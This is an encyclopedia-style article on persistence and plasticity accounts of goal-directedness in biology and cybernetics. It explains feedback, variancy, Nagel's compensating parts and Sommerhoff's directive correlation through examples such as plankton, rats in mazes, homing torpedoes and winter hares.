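# Persistence and plasticity accounts of goal-directedness

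## What it means to define a goal by where a system ends up

Persistence and plasticity accounts of goal-directedness are theories, mainly from the philosophy of biology, about what it is for an organism, a part of an organism or a machine to have a goal. On these accounts, a system has a goal when it reaches or maintains the same end state from many starting points and despite obstacles. *What does it mean to be an agent?* (2023) defines the goal as the end state itself.

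Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a student on her way to a lecture. She heads for the lecture hall whether she starts from the dining hall or her dormitory, and if she stops to greet a friend, she continues on her way afterwards. Her arrival is an outcome, a state of the world that her steps and the layout of the campus produce together. Her steps and turns are her actions, meaning her contribution to the outcome. Meeting the friend is a perturbation, a change that would alter the outcome if she did not respond to it. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards the goal after a perturbation, and plasticity is the ability to reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes. If she finds a gate locked and walks round by the library, her detour is a compensation, a change in action that cancels the effect of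 the perturbation on the outcome. The range is the set of conditions under which she still gets there. It has limits, since a bad enough snowstorm would keep her at home.

Reaching a place is weak evidence that a student had it as her goal. Lee and McShea point out that even a random walker on an open plane eventually reaches any given spot, so what matters is how much better the student does than a baseline of random movement.

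"Persistence" and "plasticity" also have other meanings. In the study of random walks, "persistence" means continuing in the same direction. A bacterium swimming steadily away from its food would be highly persistent in that sense, but not at all in the sense used here. "Plasticity" here does not refer to learning or changes in the brain. Some writers on goals also distinguish the two terms differently. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, reserves "persistence" for holding a course despite perturbations and "plasticity" for changing course to compensate for them.

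### Future causes, vital forces and minds

Most scientific explanations cite causes that come before their effects. An explanation by goals seems to do the reverse, as when the student turns left now because of a lecture hall she will enter in ten minutes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* says that a goal "determines a process, yet lies in the future". Spinoza, whom *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* quotes, objected that the doctrine of final causes turned nature upside down by taking causes for effects and effects for causes.

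Some biologists tried to avoid the future cause by putting a special force in the present. Their favourite evidence was equifinality, in which different initial states lead to the same final state. The zoologist Werner Muller recounts that in 1891 and 1892 Hans Driesch violently shook two-cell sea-urchin embryos. A normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, from each half of a divided egg, or from two eggs fused together. Driesch concluded that no physical process could do this, and that a soul-like factor must steer development with foresight of the finished animal. His view is a form of vitalism, the doctrine that natural science cannot explain life.

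Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, answered that Driesch was thinking of the physics of closed systems. In a closed system, such as the planets in their orbits, a different starting state leads to a different final state. Organisms are open systems, which take in and give off matter and energy. Any open system that settles into a steady state must show equifinality, so the sea urchin breaks no physical law. But if equifinality follows from being an open system in a steady state, then equifinality alone cannot show that a system has a goal.

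Another option is to explain the goal by appeal to a mind. The student already intends to hear the lecture before she sets off, so nothing in the future has to act on anything. This is probably right for her. But the philosopher Ernest Nagel saw that it would not work as a general account, because people also ascribe goals to organisms that have no beliefs, to parts of organisms and to machines. For example, a tadpole's development can be described as directed at becoming a frog, though the tadpole does not want anything. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews Nagel's argument.

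Persistence and plasticity accounts treat a statement about a goal as a statement about a pattern across many cases, actual and possible. Fulda's example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if the gazelle had run straight on, the cheetah would have done the same. Each turn has an ordinary cause in the cheetah's nerves and muscles a moment earlier. A statement about the cheetah's goal adds information about the turns it would have made in other circumstances, and that information is true or false now. An amoeba hunting other single-celled creatures shows much the same pattern through quite different mechanisms, and we can observe this without settling whether the amoeba has a mind.

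Philosophers still disagree about whether this pattern of behaviour is what having a goal consists in, or only good evidence of something inside the system. Okasha accuses Nagel of conflating the two, arguing that people may well recognise goals by watching behaviour, but that the goal itself depends on an inner state that represents the end. The objection is fair as a point of logic, but someone who rejects the pattern as a definition can still use it as evidence.

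### Russell's marks of goal-directed activity

E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist, described the pattern in his 1945 book *The Directiveness of Organic Activities*. The relevant chapter, which reappeared in abridged form as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), lists five marks that Russell thought usually, but not always, held.

1. *Action stops once the system reaches the goal.* A beetle on its back struggles until it is upright. It also gives up struggling if someone offers it an object to cling to, which suggests that the end state is what stops the effort, and not the completion of a fixed routine. Russell took a better test from the pathologist A. E. Boycott. An animal that has lost a lot of blood makes new red cells until the count is normal, and an animal with an extra transfusion destroys the surplus. When experimenters bled a rabbit and quickly put the blood back, neither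 process started.

2. *If the system does not reach the goal, action usually goes on.* A salmon leaps at a waterfall until it gets over or falls back exhausted. The northern flicker, an American woodpecker, commonly lays five to nine eggs, but one bird in Massachusetts laid 71 in 73 days while someone kept robbing its nest. Persistence need not be clever. Sparrows went on rebuilding a nest in Russell's roof-gutter however often people cleared it away.

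3. *The action may vary.* Where one method fails the organism may try others. H. S. Jennings directed a stream of fine particles at *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives fixed in a tube. It bent away, then reversed the beat of its cilia (the hairs that drive water towards its mouth), then contracted into the tube again and again for ten to fifteen minutes, and at last tore itself loose and swam off. The order was not rigid. Where several methods normally work together, one may also make up for another. Rats that can no longer regulate their temperature properly, because they have lost the pituitary gland, build far more nest.

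4. *The system can reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings.* A newt that loses the lens of its eye grows a new one from the upper edge of the iris, a tissue that plays no part in forming the lens in the embryo. If a biologist squeezes certain sponges through fine silk, the separate cells gather and form the essential parts of a new sponge within five or six days.

5. *Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.* A flatworm that has shrunk through long starvation will, if someone cuts it in two, still produce two complete worms. They are tiny, and each half uses up its own tissue to make the missing parts.

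The evidence behind the list is uneven. Jennings's observation has held up well, since Fulda cites experiments from 2019 in which *Stentor* again switched between several behaviours in a non-random order. But Russell's most striking case of compensation is a claim by the surgeon Alexis Carrel, which Russell repeats without any measurements. Carrel claimed that a wound heals along the same curve even when one of the two tissues that close it cannot do its work. The first mark also fits poorly with goals that a system maintains rather than reaches, such as a steady body temperature. Russell could say only that temperature regulation falls to the minimum that maintenance requires.

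Russell also saw that some of the marks are not peculiar to living things. A stone rolling downhill comes to a stop, and a physical system may reach the same stable equilibrium from several starting points. He thought the distinctive features were active persistence, the use of alternative means and success in the face of difficulty. He traced these to a mostly unconscious striving, which he believed no inorganic system shared, though he warned against reading conscious purpose into organisms in general. An observer can check for the marks without accepting that organisms strive. A homing torpedo, one of Lee and McShea's standard examples, finds its target from different launching points and resumes its course after being diverted, which is a problem for anyone who uses the marks to separate living things from everything else.

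### A short history

Machines of this kind were already in the literature when Russell's book came out. In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that explanation by purpose had been discredited chiefly because people took it to imply a cause later than its effect. They tied purpose instead to feedback, in which the remaining error corrects the behaviour, and their paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's criterion was plasticity, or success under varied circumstances. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, dates this concept to 1947, and Braithwaite set it out again in a book of 1953. Gerd Sommerhoff's analysis appeared in 1950. Nagel worked on the subject from the 1950s and gave his mature view, which rests on parts that compensate for one another, in lectures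 of 1977. Biologists had their own word, "teleonomy", which Colin Pittendrigh coined in 1958. According to Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, it served to keep respectable talk of purpose apart from the vitalism of Driesch's day. Philosophers then largely turned from goals to biological functions. Okasha suggests several reasons: cybernetics declined, the main analyses of goals ran into conceptual trouble, and biologists speak of functions every day but seldom of goals. Interest has returned since about 2012, through work by Daniel McShea and Denis Walsh among others, and recent accounts differ widely. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, revive the vocabulary of intelligence and mind, though they require only persistence and plasticity for the lower forms of goal pursuit. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026) is more restrictive, and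 denies that a part which can survive and reproduce only inside a larger whole is a good candidate for having goals. Dresow and Love think the new enthusiasm for teleonomy is misplaced.

### Goals and functions

A goal is what a behaviour tends toward, whereas a function is what a part or trait is for. Okasha uses the example of a stag's antlers. It makes sense to ask what the antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything that could reach or fail to reach an end state. Only activities, processes and the systems that carry them out can have goals. A behaviour's goal can usually be attributed to the whole animal as well. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, then that is also the swallow's goal in flying south. Functions cannot always be attributed to the whole animal in this way.

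When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two are often the same. A bird's courtship dance, for example, has attracting a mate as both its goal and its function. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the two can differ, using the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. He said their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can test with lamps, while the function of the movement is to maintain their supply of oxygen, which varies with sunlight. Okasha notes that the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but he accepts that goals and functions can differ. On the usual theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, and this effect may only accompany the outcome that the animals hold steady. He is less persuaded that the goal and function differ when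 achieving the goal causes the benefit. If steady light itself led to some advantage, selection would have favoured the steady light too, and a biologist could call either the light or the advantage the function.

On these accounts, a system's evolutionary history therefore does not determine its goal. Fulda also treats the question of what a system's goal is as independent of the question of how it evolved. To find the goal, one has to change the conditions and see what stays the same.

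### The decisions an investigator has to make

To find out whether the plankton have a goal, and what it is, an investigator must first choose a definition, which could require feedback from the goal, success by varied routes, or parts that compensate for each other. The investigator must then describe what the animals do (swim up or down) separately from what happens around them (sun and cloud), because Sommerhoff's central idea, directive correlation, is a match between action and circumstance. The next step is to look for something that stays constant. The swimming changes all day, so the investigator looks at its outcome, the brightness of the water around each animal.

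The investigator then perturbs the system, perhaps by shading the tank or lighting it from below, and compares the animals with others that merely drift. Suppose the brightness around the animals stays nearly constant. Their oxygen supply or distance from predators may have stayed constant too, and the investigator must decide which of these is the goal. The animals may also be regulating nothing, and simply float back to one level as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Some animals will never reach the steady light, perhaps because the tank is too shallow, and the investigator must decide whether they still had the goal. Okasha concludes that no account based on the behaviour of systems has yet managed to exclude the marble, pick out a single goal and allow for goals that a system misses or that do not exist.

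## Choosing what has to be shown: feedback, varied routes or compensating parts

An experimenter who shades the plankton's tank first has to decide what result would show that the animals have a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues looked for signals from the goal that correct the behaviour while it is under way. Braithwaite looked for success in many different circumstances, and Nagel looked for parts of a system that compensate for changes in one another. An animal or machine can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the choice of definition can change whether it counts as goal-directed.

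### Correction by feedback

In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the feedback definition to war work. Wiener and Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. A gunner needs that forecast but doesn't need to know what the pilot is thinking.

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study any object through its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that change it), leaving its internal structure aside. They called this the behaviouristic method. By "behaviour" they meant any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, which covers almost everything, so they narrowed it in steps.

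Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output. A thrown ball doesn't supply that energy, and a soaring bird only controls energy that stays in the air around it, so neither behaviour is active. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock is made for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful because its movement has no final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself.

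The definition's weak point is the phrase "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that the definition was vague and "operationally largely meaningless". They defended the concept by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink selects the purpose of bringing the glass to the mouth, and does not command each muscle in turn. This is odd support for a behaviouristic method, because it relies on introspection.

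Engineers speak of feedback when part of a machine's output returns to it as input. In positive feedback, the returning part adds to the original signal, as in some amplifiers. In negative feedback, the remaining error controls the behaviour, and signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, and graded this behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows a source, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

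Their example of a device was a machine that tries to hit a moving light, steering by the direction and intensity of the light itself. Some invented numbers show how the correction works. Suppose the light is 20 degrees to the machine's right, and that every second the machine turns by a fraction k of the remaining error. Then

new error = (1 − k) × old error.

If k is 0.5, the error falls from 20 degrees to 10, then 5, then 2.5. If the light then jumps 8 degrees to the right, the error rises to 10.5 and the same rule starts to shrink it again. The machine needs no map of the route or record of the jump. If k is 1.5, the machine turns too far each time, but the errors still shrink (20, −10, 5, −2.5). If k is 2.5, the errors grow (20, −30, 45, −67.5), and the machine swings wider each time and misses.

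Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure and attributed it to feedback without enough damping. They compared it with the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. When such a patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more widely as it gets closer, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

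On this definition, an investigator has to show that signals from the goal reach the system while it is acting, and that its actions depend on its error relative to the goal. Reaching the goal is not enough to show this, because an engineer could aim a machine that cannot detect light so that it hits a lamp without any feedback. Covering the light sensor halfway through the run would distinguish a machine that steers by light from one that was only aimed, especially if someone also moved the lamp.

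### Success in varied circumstances

Braithwaite did not require any particular mechanism. Salmon writes in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* that Braithwaite was interested in cases where conscious intention seems absent, such as rats in mazes and homing torpedoes, and asked whether a future state could legitimately explain anything about them.

Consider a rat at one moment in a maze. The state of the rat and its circumstances (where it is, which corridors are open) together start a chain of causes and effects. In some circumstances the chain ends at the food and in others it does not. For a system in a given state, with a goal G, one can collect the favourable circumstances into a set:

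V = all circumstances c such that the causal chain that starts in c ends in G.

The rat's behaviour is plastic with respect to the food if V contains a variety of circumstances. Every chain in the set runs forwards in the ordinary way, and all the chains have the same ending.

Braithwaite used "variancy" for success under many conditions. According to Salmon, Braithwaite reserved "plasticity" for having more than one way to reach the goal, as when a rat tries another corridor because the usual one is blocked. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) counts both as plasticity. The conditions include much more than starting positions. For a torpedo, they include the weather, the state of the sea and whatever the target does to escape.

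An investigator can learn what is in V by deducing it from how a system works or by observing what the system does. An engineer with a torpedo's drawings can deduce which of a ship's evasive manoeuvres the torpedo will cope with. Braithwaite thought that saying "it is trying to hit the ship" was then only shorthand for a longer causal explanation, and not very interesting philosophically. Nobody can make such a deduction for a rat, so people learn which obstacles it can overcome by watching rats, and here he thought that an explanation by goals was both legitimate and interesting.

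Suppose observers have seen a rat reach the food from six entrances, and with either of two corridors blocked. If they now block a third corridor, they can predict that the rat will find another route, even though they know little about its brain. They could not predict this from a full account of the muscle movements that took the rat to the food yesterday.

Braithwaite left open the possibility that physiologists would one day produce a complete causal account of the rat. Explaining the rat's behaviour by its goal would then become shorthand too. How informative a goal explanation is therefore depends on what people know. The system's plasticity does not depend on this knowledge, since the torpedo is just as plastic after the engineer finishes the calculation as it was before.

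Relying on past cases makes it hard to deal with goals that a system rarely or never reaches. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield raised a separate objection, that any process looks plastic if its starting conditions are divided finely enough. Suppose a defective rat finds the food from one entrance and wanders aimlessly from all the others. If moving one molecule at the good entrance creates a new starting condition, the rat now succeeds from two starting conditions, and moving another molecule makes three.

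Kodaj replies that the investigator must describe the end state and the activity leading up to it at the same level of detail. This blocks the trick, since someone who counts molecular differences at the entrance must also count them at the food. But it doesn't settle which level is right, and a long list of successful trials shows little until the investigator says which differences between the trials matter.

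Under Braithwaite's definition, an investigator can test whether a system is goal-directed by varying the circumstances in ways that should make a difference and recording how often the system still reaches the end state. The investigator doesn't need to examine the system's internal workings.

### Parts that compensate for one another

Nagel took most of his examples from physiology, where the typical system keeps something steady and does not travel anywhere. In *Teleology*, Tugby describes Nagel's scheme as having a system S, an environment E and a goal state G, which must be distinctive of that kind of system and not merely a state it happens to be in. The system has parts A, B, C and so on that affect whether it is in G. Each part has a state variable, and the list of their values at a moment, (Ax, By, Cz, …), gives the state of the whole system.

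Nagel called a change in one variable a "primary variation" if it would take S out of G if the other variables kept their values. S is "directively organised" towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, other parts change so that S is still in G later or is on its way back. A further variable for E lets the scheme cover changes in the environment. Directive organisation comes in degrees, because some systems can cope with a wider range of primary variations than others.

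His textbook example, as Okasha reports it, was the water in human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent. In a simplified version, S is a person and G is blood that is 90 per cent water. A is the gut, with a variable for how fast water enters the blood from it, and B is the kidneys, with a variable for how fast they remove water. The two rates start out equal. Suppose the blood consists of 4.5 litres of water and 0.5 litres of everything else. These amounts are illustrative, and in a real body much of any extra water would move into the tissues.

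The person has a large drink, and half a litre more water than usual enters the blood. This is a primary variation, because if the kidneys carried on at the old rate, the blood would now be 5.0 litres of water in 5.5 litres, or 90.9 per cent. In a healthy person the kidneys (B) compensate for the extra water (A) by producing more urine until they have removed the extra half litre and the blood is back at 90 per cent.

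Suppose the person then loses half a litre of water from the blood by sweating. The blood now contains 4.0 litres of water in a total of 4.5 litres, or 88.9 per cent. The kidneys can slow further loss but cannot replace the water, which has to come from the tissues or from another drink. The range of changes the system can survive therefore depends on what the investigator includes in S. A system that includes thirst and drinking can recover from losses that the kidneys alone could not correct.

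The investigator also has to say how closely the blood must stay to 90 per cent, because gaining or losing half a litre moves the figure by only about one percentage point. Someone who accepted "about 90 per cent" might judge the blood constant even in a person whose kidneys were doing nothing to regulate it. The useful baseline is the figure the blood would have reached if the kidneys had kept to their old rate.

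Following Sommerhoff, Nagel also required the variables to be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that the value of one at a given moment must not fix the value of another at that moment. His example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weights on arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed can go with any position of the arms. No law of nature ties the two together, so they vary together only because of the way someone connected them.

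The gut and the kidneys pass the same test, since a patient whose kidneys have failed can drink a litre of water and produce hardly any urine. In a healthy person, the rates at which the gut absorbs water and the kidneys excrete it are linked. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain releases more of the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain water. Nagel's definition does not specify the mechanism that produces the compensation, so an investigator can apply it without knowing about vasopressin. But the investigator does have to identify the parts, show that one changes to make up for another, and show that they could have varied separately. Nagel meant the last requirement to rule out pendulums and marbles in bowls, and critics have questioned whether it does.

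The feedback definition and the independence requirement are closely related. Tugby finds it difficult to think of a negative feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent, and suggests treating feedback as one mechanism that meets Nagel's more abstract requirement. He leaves open whether other mechanisms meet it too.

### A torpedo and a frog

A homing torpedo has a goal on all three definitions, but each calls for a different test. To test for feedback, one could cut off the signal from the target mid-run and see whether the torpedo still followed the ship. To apply Braithwaite's definition, one would fire torpedoes in different seas at ships that dodged in different ways. For Nagel's, one would take the torpedo's heading and rudder angle as two of the variables. If a wave knocks the torpedo off course, the rudder moves to correct the heading, and a torpedo with a jammed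 rudder would miss. The two variables are independent because, with the steering disconnected, any rudder angle could occur with any heading.

The definitions classify a frog's strike at a fly differently. Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that the strike is too fast for feedback, because nerve impulses would not have time to travel from the retina through the nervous system to the muscles before the strike was over. They therefore classed it as purposeful but not teleological. On Braithwaite's account, the timing of the signals does not matter. If the frog hits flies at many distances and angles, its behaviour is plastic with respect to catching them.

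On Nagel's scheme, whether the frog is directively organised towards catching the fly depends on the period considered. If the fly walks a centimetre to the left before the frog strikes, the old aim would miss, but the frog compensates by changing its aim. Once the strike has started, no part of the frog can compensate for a movement of the fly. The frog is therefore directively organised towards catching the fly while aiming, but not during the fraction of a second that the strike lasts.

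This seems the most sensible description of the frog, and Rosenblueth and colleagues came close to it. They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because signals from the goal are needed "at some time" to direct it. This claim is hard to reconcile with their class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, but it makes sense for the frog if the relevant signals are the ones it received before it struck.

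### Defining goals by behaviour or by what is inside

Braithwaite's definition is the most purely behavioural of the three. Rosenblueth and colleagues also called their method behaviouristic, but whether an error signal controls an action depends partly on what happens inside the system. Nagel's definition requires a list of the system's parts. The main disagreement behind the choice between them is over how much a definition should refer to a system's internal workings.

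Nagel wanted to stay close to behaviour. In 1977 he argued against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program, mainly a genetic one, guides it. Mayr thought that negative feedback only made such processes more precise. According to Okasha, Nagel replied that nobody can see the program, so people must be judging that a process has a goal on some other basis. Nagel also pointed out that the knee jerk is programmed but does not seem to have a goal. Okasha objects that Nagel confuses how people recognise a goal with what makes it one. This answers Nagel's first point, but the knee jerk remains a problem for Mayr. Another problem is Mayr's reliance on a genetic program, which Okasha regards as at best a metaphor because genes respond so much to their surroundings.

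A behavioural definition also avoids circularity. Nagel thought that a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system, so the kidneys have the function of removing water because this helps to keep the blood at 90 per cent water. Tugby points out that this account would be useless if one had to know the parts' functions before finding the goal. Tests of plasticity and persistence let the investigator find the goal first.

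Another advantage of defining goal-directedness by behaviour is that it lets us compare systems as different as the cheetah and the amoeba, which a definition based on their machinery would separate. Rosenblueth and colleagues found the same broad classes of behaviour in organisms and machines, despite deep differences in their materials and use of energy.

Okasha draws the opposite conclusion from this variety. Knowing how a tadpole turns into a frog doesn't help a biologist explain how a salmon finds its way back to the stream where it hatched. He suspects that such processes may have little in common except that they remind people of someone consciously aiming at something. He also observes that people often pursue a goal only briefly, or give up when their first attempt fails. We still say they had the goal, which he attributes to what was in their minds, since their behaviour was hardly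 persistent.

A behavioural account has a reply to the point about human beings. Someone who looks for her keys for ten minutes and gives up has still searched in several places and gone back to searching after interruptions. The account can say that she had the goal for ten minutes and would have reached it only in a narrow range of conditions. The worry about variety is harder to answer, because a definition can be easy to test and still group together things that have no interesting property in common.

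On Okasha's own view, a goal-directed system compares its actual state with an inner state that represents its goal, and changes the actual state to match. This resembles the error signal of 1943, but the goal there was the final state that an observer interpreted as the purpose. Okasha requires the system itself to represent the goal. The light-seeking machine can steer by the light without representing a collision with the lamp, so it could pass the feedback test and fail Okasha's. The representation doesn't have to be conscious. Even so, Okasha admits that it is unclear whether his account would cover development, because it would probably have to say that a tadpole's genes represent the adult frog, which is controversial.

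Other recent philosophers have kept persistence and plasticity but changed the rest of the account. Kodaj combines Braithwaite's plasticity with Nagel's persistence in a single definition: x has the goal of reaching G if x has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach G. By this definition, a rat that finds the food from one entrance but starts scratching its ear when put down at any other does not have feeding as its goal. Because the definition refers to a disposition, it concerns what the rat would do, and past trials are only evidence of this.

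Kodaj also defines a stronger kind of teleology, which he calls "spooky", in which the disposition cannot be reduced to the properties of the system's parts or of anything else outside it. Tugby explores a similar idea, that goal-directedness is an irreducible power of certain complex systems. He turns to it after trying to state Nagel's kind of theory in terms of what a system would do in other circumstances. He finds that the obvious versions either have counterexamples or become empty, mainly because of goals that a system fails to reach. Irreducibility makes very little difference to someone testing a rat in a maze, because the trials would be the same whether or not the disposition could be reduced to the rat's parts, and their results could not settle the question.

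Fulda wants to use both approaches. On the account that looks inside the organism, which he calls organisational, an organism's goal is to maintain its own organisation, and its parts form a network in which each helps to produce and maintain the others. This explains how something with goals can exist in a physical world, but Fulda argues that it gets the goals wrong. An animal trying to eat an insect has a goal, even though it will not die if the insect gets away. The account that looks at behaviour, which he calls ecological, defines goals by persistence and plasticity, and adds that the system draws on a repertoire of possible responses. This gets the goals right but doesn't explain what makes the responses possible.

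Fulda's solution is to use behaviour first, to say what an agent is, and then organisation, to explain how living things manage to be agents. He compares this with the study of viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, milk and water are made of different molecules, but physicists can study how they all flow without tracking each molecule. The comparison suits this order of work, but it makes the study of goals seem more precise than it is, since viscosity has an agreed unit and goal-directedness does not. For the plankton, this order would mean first using lamps to establish that the animals keep the light around them steady, and only then asking which receptors and muscles do it.

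## Describing the system for the test: Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Before switching on the lamps, the investigator has to separate what the plankton do from what happens around them. Sommerhoff (1950), in *Analytical biology*, based his account of goals on the fit between the two. He used the term directive correlation for cases where an action suits the circumstance it meets because an earlier event influenced both. He called the earlier event the coenetic variable, from the Greek for "common", because it is a common cause.

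### The definition, step by step

Suppose a cloud covers the sun over a pond at noon. By ten past twelve the water is darker at every depth, and the plankton have swum upwards, so the water around them is about as bright as before. The coenetic variable is the thickness of the cloud, which affects both a circumstance (how bright the water is at each depth) and an action (the plankton's swimming). The goal is the usual brightness around the plankton.

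The swimming is directively correlated with the state of the water, with respect to that goal, if three things are true:

1. *The coenetic variable could have taken several values.* The cloud might have been thinner or thicker, or there might have been no cloud.
2. *Each value would have produced its own action and its own circumstance.* Under a thinner cloud the water would have darkened less, and the animals would not have swum up so far.
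3. *Each of those pairs would have led to the goal.* Whatever the cloud, the animals would have ended up in water of the usual brightness.

A diagram of the causes would be shaped like a diamond. Arrows run from the cloud to the swimming and to the water, and from each of these to the brightness around the animals. All four arrows run forwards in time. There may also be an arrow from the water to the swimming, but the definition does not require one.

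The claim that the swimming was directively correlated with the water is counterfactual because it is partly about what would have happened under clouds of other thicknesses, and the cloud at noon that day had only one. Someone watching the pond saw one action, one circumstance and one success, and a lucky accident would have looked the same. An experimenter cannot rerun that noon, but can put shades of different thickness over a tank on different days. This is a fair substitute only if the animals are in much the same condition each time. If they learned something from the first shade, the later trials test a slightly different system.

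### Three values and nine pairs

In an example small enough to count the cases, the coenetic variable c can be 1, 2 or 3. The circumstance and the action both equal c, and the goal is that they match. The table compares this system with one whose action is stuck at 2.

| Value of c | Circumstance | Action that follows c | Match? | Jammed action | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 2 | No |
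| 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes | 2 | No |

The working system reaches the goal in all three cases, but the jammed system reaches it only when c is 2, and in that case the two are indistinguishable.

The action and the circumstance can each be 1, 2 or 3, so there are nine possible pairs, and only (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) yield the goal. A system that chose its action at random would succeed a third of the time. The six failing pairs matter because if all nine led to the goal, the system would succeed whatever it did, and the fit between action and circumstance would not explain its success.

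The range is the set of values of c for which the system reaches the goal. It is {1, 2, 3} for the working system and {2} for the jammed one. If c could also be 4 and the working system had no fourth action, 4 would lie outside its range, but the system would still have the goal within that range. A range of one value is too small for directive correlation, because there are no other values of c for the action to match.

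A success rate also depends on how often each value comes up. Suppose c is 2 on eight days out of ten, and 1 and 3 on one day each. The jammed system now succeeds 80 per cent of the time, although its range is no wider than before. Someone who only watched might think it nearly as good as the working system. To see the difference, they would have to wait for the rare values or produce them.

This way of counting also helps with Woodfield's objection that any process looks plastic if one divides its starting conditions finely enough. Moving a molecule at the defective rat's one good entrance gives c a new value, but the same run still takes the rat to the food. The investigator should count how many different actions the system would need, and would produce, as c varies. That number is three for the working system in the table and one for the defective rat, however many molecules one moves.

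### Where to draw the line between action and circumstance

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, used Sommerhoff's scheme to define regulation, by which they meant keeping outcomes good in spite of disturbances. They listed five things to identify. For an airport, these are:

- Z, all the events that may occur there, good and bad;
- G, the good events among them;
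- R, the events in the regulator, which here is the control tower;
- S, the events in the rest of the system, such as the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks;
- D, the disturbances, such as snow or a mechanical emergency, which they identified with Sommerhoff's coenetic variable.

Their other example is a hunter firing at a pheasant. The disturbances, D, include the bird's angle of approach, the wind, the direction of the light and the hunter's posture. R contains only the variables in the hunter's brain, so the gun, like the bird, belongs to the rest of the system. The hunter regulates well if the shot hits the bird for every value of D.

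Most people would say that the hunter swings the gun, and the investigator can include the arms and gun in the system, but this changes what has to match. If the system is only the brain, its signals to the muscles have to suit the hunter's posture as well as the bird's flight, because a crouching hunter needs different movements from a standing one. If the system includes the arms and gun, the action is the direction of the barrel, and the same direction works for both postures. The shot hits the bird on either description, but the wider system has fewer circumstances to match. A claim of directive correlation is therefore incomplete until the investigator has said where the system ends.

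The investigator should also fix D before the shooting starts. No hunter hits every pheasant, so a test that requires success for every value of D is very strict. Someone could make a poor shot pass by removing from D every angle at which the hunter missed. If the hunter hit only one bird, D would then contain a single value, and the hunter would be no better than the jammed system. Listing the conditions first and then reporting which of them fall within the range is more informative.

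### Regulation, learning and evolution

The time between the coenetic variable and the goal can be short or very long. Sommerhoff used this range to cover regulation, learning and evolutionary adaptation with one definition.

The plankton's response to a cloud takes minutes and is a case of regulation. For an example of learning, suppose an experimenter decides to keep food in the left arm of a maze and runs a rat through it every day for three weeks. The decision is the coenetic variable, which explains both why the food is on the left today and, through training, why the rat turns left. If the experimenter had chosen the right arm, the food would have been there and the rat would have learned to turn right, so it would still have reached the food. A rat new to the maze may also turn left, but its turn does not depend on the experimenter's decision.

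In evolution the interval may cover thousands of generations. Some hares turn white for the winter, which makes them hard to see against snow. The coenetic variable is the region's long-term past climate. This climate explains both the snow that lies there most winters and, through natural selection, the white coats. If the region had had little snow, the winter ground would have been brown, and selection would have favoured hares that stayed brown. The "action" here is growing a winter coat, and no individual hare adjusts its coat to the ancient climate.

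The scheme brings out a real similarity, but the claims get harder to test as the interval grows. An experimenter can train a second group of rats with the food on the right, but a biologist can't rerun the evolution of hares and has to compare populations from different climates, which may differ in other ways too. It is also less clear whether the goal belongs to each hare, which grows its own coat, or to the population, which changed to suit the snow.

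Sommerhoff also allowed one directive correlation to serve another, when the goal of the first is to set up or improve the second. For example, a hare's moult depends on the length of the day. As winter approaches, the days shorten and snow becomes likely, so the season is a coenetic variable for the coat and the snow, and the match between them recurs every year. A longer-term correlation, between climate and selection, established the link between day length and moulting. Learning can do the same within one lifetime. Three weeks of training give the rat a habit of turning left, and on each run the rat also adjusts its steps to whatever lies in the corridor.

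Separating the links helps to explain failures. If the snow comes late one year, the hare still turns white on schedule and is conspicuous on brown ground, because the season has affected its coat as usual but not the ground.

### Anticipation without feedback

The hare moults before the snow arrives, so the moult cannot be a response to a mismatch between its coat and the ground. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have called the moult teleological only if signals from the goal guided it. Directive correlation requires only that the coenetic variable influence the action by some route, and that the resulting action fit the environment.

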